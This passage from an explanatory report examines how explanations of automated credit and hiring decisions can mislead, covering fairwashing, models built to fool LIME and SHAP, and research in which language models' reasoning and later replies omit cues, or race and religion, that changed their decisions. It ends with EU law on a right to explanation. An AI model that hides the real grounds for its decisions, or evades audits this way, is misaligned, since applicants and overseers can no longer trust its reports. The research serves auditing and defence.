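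Sharing the code with an auditor does not necessarily help. Hinns and colleagues used census data and DiCE to simulate a provider that avoided any counterfactual involving sex, marital status or family relationship. When the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual at the shortest distance, an auditor who checked ten people could see that it often had not. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changed features, checking the same ten people revealed no discrepancy, because many counterfactuals tied. There were eight discrepancies among the first 100 people, so the auditor would have had to check more than ten to find one. Random variation makes the auditor's job harder still. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the provider that avoided sensitive features appeared to do better on average than one that allowed all features, because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds.

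### Choosing the comparison group or the model

A bank can also influence its explanations before anybody applies, by choosing the reference data. Bordt and colleagues constructed a small dataset with two groups of people and used SHAP to explain the same decision twice. When the reference data contained only the person's own group, SHAP attributed the decision mostly to one feature. When it contained both groups, the attribution moved almost entirely to the other feature.

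The formula for a linear score shows how this could hide discrimination. Suppose Ana's bank deducted 10 points from every woman:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × woman

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If half of the reference group are women, the SHAP value for Ana's sex (its weight times her difference from the group's mean) is −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5. If the bank compares her only with other women, it is −10 × (1 − 1) = 0. SHAP is working correctly in both cases, since being a woman does not distinguish Ana from other women. The bank could even say that it compares applicants with similar people to make its explanations more relevant.

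Choosing the model gives the bank more freedom. It could train several that are about equally accurate, see what explanations each would have given past applicants, and keep the one whose explanations are least likely to cause trouble. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner could in principle find some deliberate tricks by reviewing the code, but they see no clear way for her to object to the choice of one accurate model over another.

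The bank could also select a model that does not use sex but relies on something closely related to it, such as months of part-time work. Refusal letters that cite part-time work would be faithful to the model, but women would still be refused more often. The bank would have concealed its purpose through its choice of model, so checking the explanation against the model would not expose it.

### Showing a fairer model than the one in use

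Some explanations cover a whole model instead of a single decision. The provider fits a simple model, such as a short list of rules, to imitate the complicated one, and presents it to regulators or the public as a summary. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, warned that a company could use such a summary to make an unfair model look fair, a practice they named fairwashing. In their scenario, a company that fears an audit looks for a simple model that makes mostly the same decisions as the real one but treats groups of people more equally, and shows that model to the auditor.

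A simple calculation shows how such models can exist. Suppose a bank's real model accepts 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. The imitation makes the same decisions, except that it refuses five of the accepted men and accepts five of the refused women. It accepts 55 men and 45 women, which halves the gap to 10 points, yet it agrees with the real model on 190 of the 200 applicants, or 95%. An auditor might well accept a summary with that level of agreement without realising that it hides half of the gap.

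Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how far this works on real data. They trained several types of complicated model on four datasets and looked for imitations that were less than half as unfair as the originals, using four measures of unfairness. The table gives the lowest agreement between the imitations and the real models for each dataset, and the difference between the two groups in the real models' rate of positive predictions. The COMPAS dataset covers criminal offenders in Florida, and the models predicted whether they would reoffend.

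| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in the real models | Agreement of the fairer imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | Women and men | 16–17 points | Over 92% |
| Portuguese bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and all others | 9–10 points | Over 96% |
| COMPAS | African-American and Caucasian | 24–28 points | Over 81% |
| Taiwanese credit-card defaults | Women and men | 2–3 points | Over 90% |

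The credit-card result is not very alarming, because there was hardly any gap to hide. The COMPAS models had a large gap, but hiding half of it could mean describing nearly one decision in five incorrectly. Aïvodji and colleagues found that honest imitations of the same type did not match the models' decisions much better, so an auditor could not tell from poor agreement alone that the company had chosen a misleading imitation.

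The company would not have to tailor the imitation to each complaint. Imitations designed for one group of people matched the real model's decisions about other people roughly as well. They also matched the decisions of other models trained on the same task, so a company could probably keep using the same misleading summary after updating its system.

Agreement with the model is an even weaker test for a single decision. Aïvodji and colleagues score an explanation of one person's case as fully accurate if it leads to the same decision as the model. By that standard, any rule that also refuses Ana would count as a fully accurate explanation of her refusal, whatever factors the rule uses.

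### Building a model that misleads the tools

In the methods described so far, the decision-maker controls the explanation, so a regulator might prefer to run LIME or SHAP on the model herself. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that this is not always enough, because a decision-maker can design the model to mislead the tools. Both tools run the model on artificial people, many of whom look unlike anyone in the real data. The researchers built models that discriminated against real people but not against the artificial ones.

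The researchers started with models that based their decisions entirely on a sensitive feature. The feature was race for 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data and sex for 1,000 German loan applicants. In the third dataset, Communities and Crime, the model used the racial make-up of 1,994 American communities to predict whether each had a high rate of violent crime. The researchers then disguised each model by giving the explanation tools one harmless feature to find instead, and tested the disguised models on the tenth of the data they had held back.

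| Dataset | Sensitive feature lost first place in LIME | Sensitive feature lost first place in SHAP | Agreement with the original model in the SHAP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models disguised against LIME made exactly the same decisions about real people as the originals. In the German data, the harmless feature was the ratio of loan payments to income. An applicant refused because of their sex could therefore receive an explanation about affordability. In the other two datasets, the researchers used made-up features unrelated to race, which a careful examiner might find odd.

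The disguise was less effective against SHAP. When the researchers used two harmless features instead of one, the sensitive feature dropped from first place in only 67% of cases for COMPAS and 71% for Communities and Crime. They attribute this to SHAP's completeness. If no single harmless feature can account for the whole gap from the average, SHAP spreads the gap over several features, and the sensitive one may still rank first.

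The disguised models also did not always discriminate as intended in the SHAP tests. For Communities and Crime, SHAP never ranked race first for the disguised model, but that model's outputs differed from the original's for about a quarter of the communities. The paper's introduction claims that the tools did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test case, which is stronger than these results support.

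An examiner who uses both tools has a better chance of detecting the disguise, since models disguised against LIME did not fool SHAP, and models disguised against SHAP fooled LIME only some of the time. The experiment tested an extreme case, models that decided only by race or sex, so it does not establish how well the same approach would hide a model that gives race a small weight alongside many legitimate factors. Research on such attacks has continued, especially for image recognition, and Noppel (2026) develops new attacks and defences in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*.

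### How people respond to misleading explanations

Concealment benefits a decision-maker only if people believe the explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this with law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They first showed 47 students the 37 features in a dataset about American defendants and asked which a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court, and objected most to race and sex.

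The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and sex but neither of the features the students wanted. They also produced three explanations of it, each a set of rules that matched at least 97% of the model's decisions. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

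| What the student saw | Mentions race and sex | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so these percentages are imprecise. One or two people could account for the difference between 70% and 88%, but the jump from about 10% to at least 70% is unlikely to be chance. The students' written answers also confirm that they were looking for race and sex.

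The students could not have learned from the misleading explanations that the model used race, so their trust in it doesn't show that they were gullible. The explanations could match nearly all of the decisions without mentioning race because other features in the data are correlated with it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that matches every decision can be misleading, because when two features always have the same value, the model can use one while the explanation names the other. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations described correlations and not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or sex trusted the model anyway.

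Being able to ask questions may help more than a warning. The six remaining students could explore different explanations, including how the model treated defendants of different races or sexes, and only one student trusted it. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that the other students lacked information rather than judgment.

The study asked students about a model for use on other people, not about a refusal of their own. A refused applicant has more reason to be suspicious. She also typically knows less about the law than a law student, and sees a sentence or two about her own case instead of a page of rules. The results are probably more relevant to reviewers, who have to decide whether a system is acceptable from what its owner shows them.

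### Evidence from systems in use

Researchers built all of the manipulated systems described above, and the scenarios in Goethals and colleagues are imaginary. These studies show that concealment is possible, and easy in its mildest form, but none documents a lender, employer or agency deliberately manipulating explanations for real applicants.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the practice is rare. An applicant who receives a true but convenient reason has nothing to report, because she never sees the reasons the bank rejected. The bank may not have a record of them either, if an employee just ran the program again. Somebody would need access to a model, or help from an insider, to discover that it was built to fool LIME or SHAP. But a reviewer has no basis for assuming that any particular letter is deceitful, since an honest bank also has to choose among true reasons.

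If decision-makers conceal their reasons, they probably prefer the milder methods. Building a deceptive model takes expertise, may change decisions that the bank cares about, and leaves evidence in the code. A component that separates real applicants from artificial ones would be hard to justify to a court, but a bank that measures changes in percentages can correctly say that this is a sensible way to compare income with debt.

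## Reasons written by language models

When a language model writes the reasons for a decision, it can omit the factor that changed the outcome, even if nobody at the company intended it to. A lender or employer might have the model decide applications, or only have it turn another system's output into a letter. Most research concerns models that explain their own decisions. Researchers usually add or change a factor, confirm that this changes the outcome, and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it.

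### Three texts from one model

Suppose Ana's bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads her file and decides whether to lend. Her appeal could then involve three texts. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may also contain reasons, such as "your debts are high for your income". If Ana complains, an employee might ask the model why it refused her and copy the reply into a letter.

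A language model writes text in small pieces, each depending on the text before it. The reasoning comes before the decision, so it can influence it. Reasons that come after the word "refused" cannot have influenced the refusal, although the same factors may have produced both. If the model writes a reply weeks later and the bank has not kept the reasoning, the model has only the file and the decision to go on, and can do little more than suggest why a lender might refuse somebody like Ana.

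Ana would normally see only the reasons the model gives in its answer or in a later reply, not the model's reasoning. The bank might not have that reasoning either, because some companies that sell access to models do not release it.

### The hint test

Researchers cannot look up the real reason for a language model's decision, so they supply one themselves. In the hint test, they add a cue to the input, check whether the decision changes, and then check whether the model's text mentions the cue. The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls the foundational demonstration for modern language models. Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their explanations did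 not mention it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a later version of the test, with these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

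The score is the share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. If a cue changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, the score is 40%. In a lending version of the test, the bank's model might approve Ana's corrected file but refuse the same file when a colleague's note recommending refusal is added. If the rationale discussed only her debts, it would omit the note that changed the decision.

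According to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model used a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of cue. One kind only reordered the answers, so the reasoning had no added text to mention. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little relation to their size.

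Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the developer may have updated the model. A score therefore describes a model under particular test conditions, so a bank could not quote it as a general measure of how honest its letters are.

The test has other limits. Young ran each question once with each cue, so some answers might have changed anyway, although he used settings that reduce random variation. The test also detects only whether a model omits the planted cue. A model that always mentions the professor might still never mention an applicant's sex, and the rest of its reasoning might be wrong even when it acknowledges the cue. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that researchers have to design such tests separately for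 each task or shortcut.

### How the score depends on the grader

Researchers also have to decide what counts as acknowledging a cue. Young graded the same cases in two ways. The first used the model Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning depended on the cue to reach its answer. The second used a program that counted any text containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three models to classify the rest.

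| What the cue claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favoured this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
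| A stolen answer key gave this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference is clearest with the professor cue, where nearly all of the reasoning passed the test that accepted key phrases but little more than half passed the test that required it to depend on the cue. Much of the reasoning probably mentioned the professor and then justified the answer on other grounds. The models' rankings also change between the two methods, although Young says they are stable. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first under the method with key phrases to seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rises from ninth to third.

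Graders also need a rule for doubtful cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has its grader count a cue as undisclosed whenever the grader is uncertain. This is a reasonable precaution for someone monitoring a model, but it lowers the score. If the reasoning in Ana's file mentions the colleague's note in passing and then discusses debt for two pages, a reviewer would likewise have to decide whether it has disclosed the note's influence.

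### Cues that appear in the reasoning but not the answer

The results so far concern the model's reasoning, which an applicant seldom sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched essentially the same runs for words related to the cue, first in the reasoning and then in the answer. The model had followed the cue in 10,506 cases, this time including the reordered answers.

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer does not mention the cue |
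|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the cue** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning does not mention the cue** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

On this measure, someone who read only the answers would miss the cue in about two thirds of cases, and in most of those the reasoning would show it. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the cue ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in its reasoning 93% of the time, but in none of its 819 answers.

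The kind of cue also mattered. When the models followed the professor, they mentioned this in both texts in 58.8% of cases, but when they followed the stolen answer key, in 62.7% of cases they mentioned it only in the reasoning. An applicant would want to know whether letters leave out embarrassing grounds more often than respectable ones, but results from exam questions cannot answer that.

These percentages come from a rough method. The search words included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning without referring to the cue. The models were also told to select exactly one answer and were not required to justify it, so some answers may have omitted the cue because they were short. A refusal letter, by contrast, has to give reasons. The gap between the reasoning and the answers is large enough that these problems may not explain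 all of it, but the 55.4% figure does not predict how often letters would omit a ground.

### Asking the model afterwards

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasons models give when asked later. The researchers had three open-weight models list five items of some kind, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 requests for which one item, such as Einstein, appeared almost every time.

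The researchers then added an instruction to the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, telling it to leave that item out. Some instructions gave a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that the model hated humans. The item appeared in over 99% of lists before the change and in 7% to 44% afterwards, depending on the model and the reason given. This is good evidence that written reasoning can affect the answer that follows.

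Next, the researchers asked why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Disclosed a mild ground | Disclosed an extreme ground |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Many replies gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields, instead of the planted one. All three models disclosed the extreme planted reason much less often than the mild one. If the same held for lending, asking the model for its reasons would be least likely to reveal the real one when it was hardest to defend.

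The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it for all 30,000 lists. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of lists with a mild ground, so those lists had no omission to explain. If the researchers counted them, the model could have disclosed the ground for as many as 63% of the items it left out. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme grounds only to about 7%.

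Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. In the smallest model, they found that internal activity during the replies resembled patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. This resemblance does not establish an intention to deceive. With or without that intention, the problem for an appeal is that the reply sounds like an explanation but can omit the ground for the decision, even when the model has written that ground in its own reasoning.

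### Information that arrives through a tool

A bank's model might receive Ana's application directly but fetch her credit report through a tool, software that the model can call for information. Its reasoning may treat these two sources differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions without a single correct answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's views.

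The evidence of the user's views was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They took the answers that matched the user's views and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to adapt to those views, not counting passing mentions.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence was raw. They also stated it less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Telling a model that somebody would monitor its reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A second grader scored every model higher but found the same main pattern.

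Some of these omissions may not be failures, because a model could match the user's views by coincidence, in which case there was no adaptation to disclose. Each question had two sides, and the evidence pointed to each side equally often. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers that took a stance matched the user's views. The researchers excluded questions on which the model had already taken a firm position without the evidence, which reduces coincidental matches but does not eliminate them.

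The experiment also did not involve decisions about people. If the pattern held in lending, a remark in Ana's credit report would be less likely to appear in the model's reasoning than the same remark in her application. This would be unfortunate for her, because she wrote the application but has never seen the report.

### Hidden factors in hiring and lending

Experiments on job and loan applications more closely resemble the decisions people appeal. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the candidate's name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. The prompts told the models not to discriminate. This worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic details about the company or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates,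 interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

The researchers searched the rationales for words about race and gender and had another language model review them. In the conditions with significant differences, they found no rationale that mentioned either factor. They then examined the reasoning of Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write it out at length, on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. None of that reasoning acknowledged these factors.

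Removing names from résumés would not necessarily remove racial bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership in an alumni network to anonymous résumés, and interview rates differed depending on whether the college was historically Black or predominantly White. A college can signal things besides race, such as prestige, so they altered the internal activity that represents race in several open-weight models, and the differences mostly disappeared. This makes it more likely that race influenced the decisions, even though neither the résumés nor the models' stated reasons mentioned it.

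Karvonen and Marks decided in advance which factors to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search so that it could also find factors nobody had thought of. One language model reads a few applications and suggests what might influence a decision. The software then makes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions. When they differ, another model checks whether either rationale cites the factor as a reason for the decision. The software reports a factor if its effect is statistically significant and the rationales cite it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

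The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In one loan case, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither rationale mentioned religion.

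Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its rationales cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The reported size and significance of the effect imply that roughly 350 applications changed outcome, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. The model gave only one response to each version of an application, so many of these changes were probably random. The overall difference is good evidence that religion affected decisions, but a single changed decision is much weaker evidence that religion affected that applicant's outcome.

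Arcuschin and colleagues report effects of 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points in the hiring task. Most concern race or gender, but one model preferred candidates with better Spanish. Across all three tasks, they also found effects of English proficiency and formal writing. These could matter to an applicant who writes informally and whose decision letter mentions only her finances.

The search does not measure how often rationales are misleading overall, because it discards the many factors that the rationales regularly cite. It also counts a rationale as citing a factor even if the rationale denies that the factor played a part, so a letter stating "we did not consider your religion" would not be flagged, even if religion had changed the decision. About a third of the reported effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so some may be negligible.

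### Whether an omission makes a rationale unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. No short text can describe everything that happens inside a language model, so leaving out a cue does not make the rest false. They ran the hint test on three fairly small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning failed in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the failures.

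In one test, researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. More than 20% of the failed texts passed this test in many settings, and 60% did in one setting. In a second test, researchers retrained the model to forget individual steps of the reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Some reasoning can therefore help produce an answer and still omit a cue that changed it.

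The researchers also generated many texts for each question and calculated how likely it was that at least one would mention the cue. If n texts followed the cue and c of them mentioned it, the chance of finding a mention among k randomly chosen texts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With the professor cue, this reached almost 90% for one model with 16 texts, but stayed below 50% for the other two. With cues hidden in data labels or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of the omissions of the professor were a matter of incompleteness.

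This is less reassuring for an applicant than for a researcher. If only 10% of rationales mention a factor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 81%. But Ana receives only one letter, which has a 10% chance of mentioning it. A bank that generated 16 letters could also choose which one to send, just as it can rerun a counterfactual program until it gets a convenient result.

Incomplete reasons can defeat an appeal just as false ones do. In the loan example, the ratio of debt to income may well have been a real reason for the refusal, with religion affecting how heavily it counted. The rationale would then be true but incomplete, like "income too low" in Ana's original letter.

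Another objection is that planted hints are artificial. Real loan files do not contain notes from professors giving the answer, and models may treat such notes differently from ordinary information. This is a good reason not to apply scores from exam questions to lending. The objection is weaker for the hiring and loan experiments, which varied names, colleges and other details that real applications contain. But those experiments still simulated the decisions, and the differences in Karvonen and Marks's tests appeared or disappeared with small changes to the prompt. An employer's own system could show a larger difference, a smaller one or none.

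Written reasoning may also be more informative when the model needs it to reach the decision. Karvonen and Marks suggest this explains their results, since a model can easily justify either accepting or rejecting the same résumé but may have to work through the steps of a hard problem. If the bank's model had to calculate whether Ana could afford the repayments, a reviewer could check the figures and whether the refusal followed from them. The reviewer would have no similar way to check a general judgment that her "overall profile" was too weak. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning can leave things out, so a correct calculation would not rule out another influence on the decision.

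### A refusal letter drafted by a model

What a reviewer can learn from a letter depends on which system made the decision. If a separate scoring model refused Ana and a language model only wrote the letter, the language model has no access to the actual reason unless the bank's software supplies it. The experiments above do not measure how faithful such letters are. At best, the letter would be as faithful as the attribution or counterfactual explanation it was based on, and the language model might add plausible details of its own. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the language model a fixed list of reasons to put into words and checking that the letter contains nothing else.

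If the language model made the decision itself, the reasoning it wrote at the time is the most useful of the three texts. That reasoning can affect the decision, and in Young's runs it mentioned the cue far more often than the answer did. The bank should keep it with the letter and label any later reply as written after the decision. If a reviewer asks the model whether Ana's religion mattered and it says no, that denial is very weak evidence.

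A reviewer should also give more weight to what a rationale mentions than to what it omits. A rationale that lists an applicant's religion as counting against her is an obvious reason to investigate, but one that never mentions religion is only weak evidence that religion did not matter. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that religion changed the decision. Suppose also that rationales mention religion in 12% of the cases where it did, as in the loan experiment, and never otherwise. A rationale that does not mention religion should then lower the reviewer's estimate only to about 9%.

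A letter that doesn't give the real reasons for a decision can still be useful if it includes the figures from the file, which a language model can easily add. If Ana's letter read "your debt of 10,000 is too high for an income of 30,000", she could not infer that debt was the real reason the bank refused her, but she could tell the bank that both figures were wrong.

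## What the law requires of stated reasons

Proving that her letter gave the wrong reason would help Ana only if the law required the bank to give the right one. Courts have doctrines about the reasons human officials give, but the EU and the US also have specific rules for automated decisions and for credit. These rules generally require the stated reason to be one that actually contributed to the decision. They differ in what has to be accurate, who can check it, and what happens if it is wrong.

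### What a person can ask for under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example, given in the introductory notes (recitals) that courts use to interpret the regulation, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles her at least to have a human intervene, to give her point of view, and to contest the decision.

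Article 15 helps her find out what she is contesting. She can ask the controller, the organisation responsible for processing her data, for a copy of it. If the controller makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision; only a recital does. For that reason, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* argued in 2017 that the regulation did not require such an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

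### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the Court calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in Austria's Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more than it already had.

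D&B had told CK that it calculated her score by giving certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how D&B had predicted her behaviour. The court found that D&B had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to explain why it could not provide the information. The ruling became final, but D&B gave her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough.

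CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over. It appointed an expert, who recommended four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced her score
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

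To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted D&B to give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then see whether people with similar data had received similar scores.

The Vienna court had reason to want D&B's information checked, because it saw clear signs that the information was false. What CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court pointed out that the right to information would be useless if nobody could verify the answers, because any company could then supply incorrect ones. In 2022 it asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the person can use it to determine whether the decision was really based on that information.

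### A right to the procedure actually applied

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and people cannot contest a decision effectively if they do not understand the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

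The words "actually applied" effectively require explanations to be faithful. If an employee asks a language model why it refused Ana and copies a convincing reply into a letter, the letter complies only if it describes how the bank really reached its decision.

The Court asked for the procedure and principles, not for a ranked list of reasons. This avoids some of the ambiguity in attributions, since nobody has to choose a reference group to establish that a bank used both income and debt. Ana's bank could probably comply by telling her that it calculates a score from these two figures, that income raises the score and debt lowers it, and that it refuses anyone who scores below 40. Telling her only "income too low" would probably not comply, because it leaves out the debt figure the bank also used.

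The Court also addressed the apparent contradiction in D&B's account. If D&B had produced a profile of CK for the phone company and never shown it to her, she could get it through her right of access. D&B would also have to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why it differed from the result it had given her. A company therefore cannot comply by accurately explaining a calculation that did not produce the decision. This matters for the simplified models used in fairwashing.

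It is less clear how CK could verify D&B's explanation. When the Vienna court asked about this directly, the Court of Justice replied that the right of access allows people to check that their personal data are correct, but it did not rule that the explanation must include enough information for them to check the explanation itself. CK may have to rely on somebody else to find out whether D&B has met its duty to be accurate.

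The right to see the data could help Ana more than the explanation. If she requested a copy of her file, she would see an income of 30 and a debt of 10 and know that both were wrong. She could then ask the bank to correct both under Article 16, even though its letter had mentioned only her income. Whether the GDPR also gives her access to other evidence about the system is a separate question.

### Counterfactuals and trade secrets

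The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. Companies are likely to welcome this, because they can produce a counterfactual by running the model, without revealing the formula.

The Court did not specify which changes a company must report, or how many. Ana's bank could truthfully report the change in income that would have got her the loan without mentioning the change in debt. Ana could object that she must be able to understand which of her data the bank used, and that she cannot learn from a counterfactual about income that it used her debt. Her reading of the judgment seems the better one, but the Court did not discuss companies that choose a convenient counterfactual from several true ones. A bank whose model has hundreds of inputs would also have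 to omit most of them to keep its explanation concise.

D&B's other defence was trade secrecy. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would compromise a company's trade secrets. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

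The Vienna court had suggested that a reviewer with this confidential information could also check whether the company had told the person the truth. The Court of Justice discussed only how much to disclose, but its ruling does not prevent a reviewer from making that check. Data protection authorities have a separate power under the GDPR to obtain any information they need for their work.

The ruling did not end CK's case. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the judgment, notes that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The judgment came more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B. Even if CK wins, she gets an explanation but not necessarily a phone contract. The judgment mentions other rights that she could use the explanation to exercise, including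 the rights to correct her data, contest the decision and claim compensation. It does not say that a false explanation makes the decision invalid.

These rights also depend on the decision counting as automated. A bank could argue that an employee made the decision and only used the computer's output as advice. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

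### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a right to an explanation that applies even when a human makes the final decision. Under the European Union's *Article 86*, a person can demand one from the deployer, which is the organisation using the AI system, under these conditions:

- The deployer based its decision on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers areas such as employment, education and essential services, which include credit scoring for individuals.
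- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can make further exceptions. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

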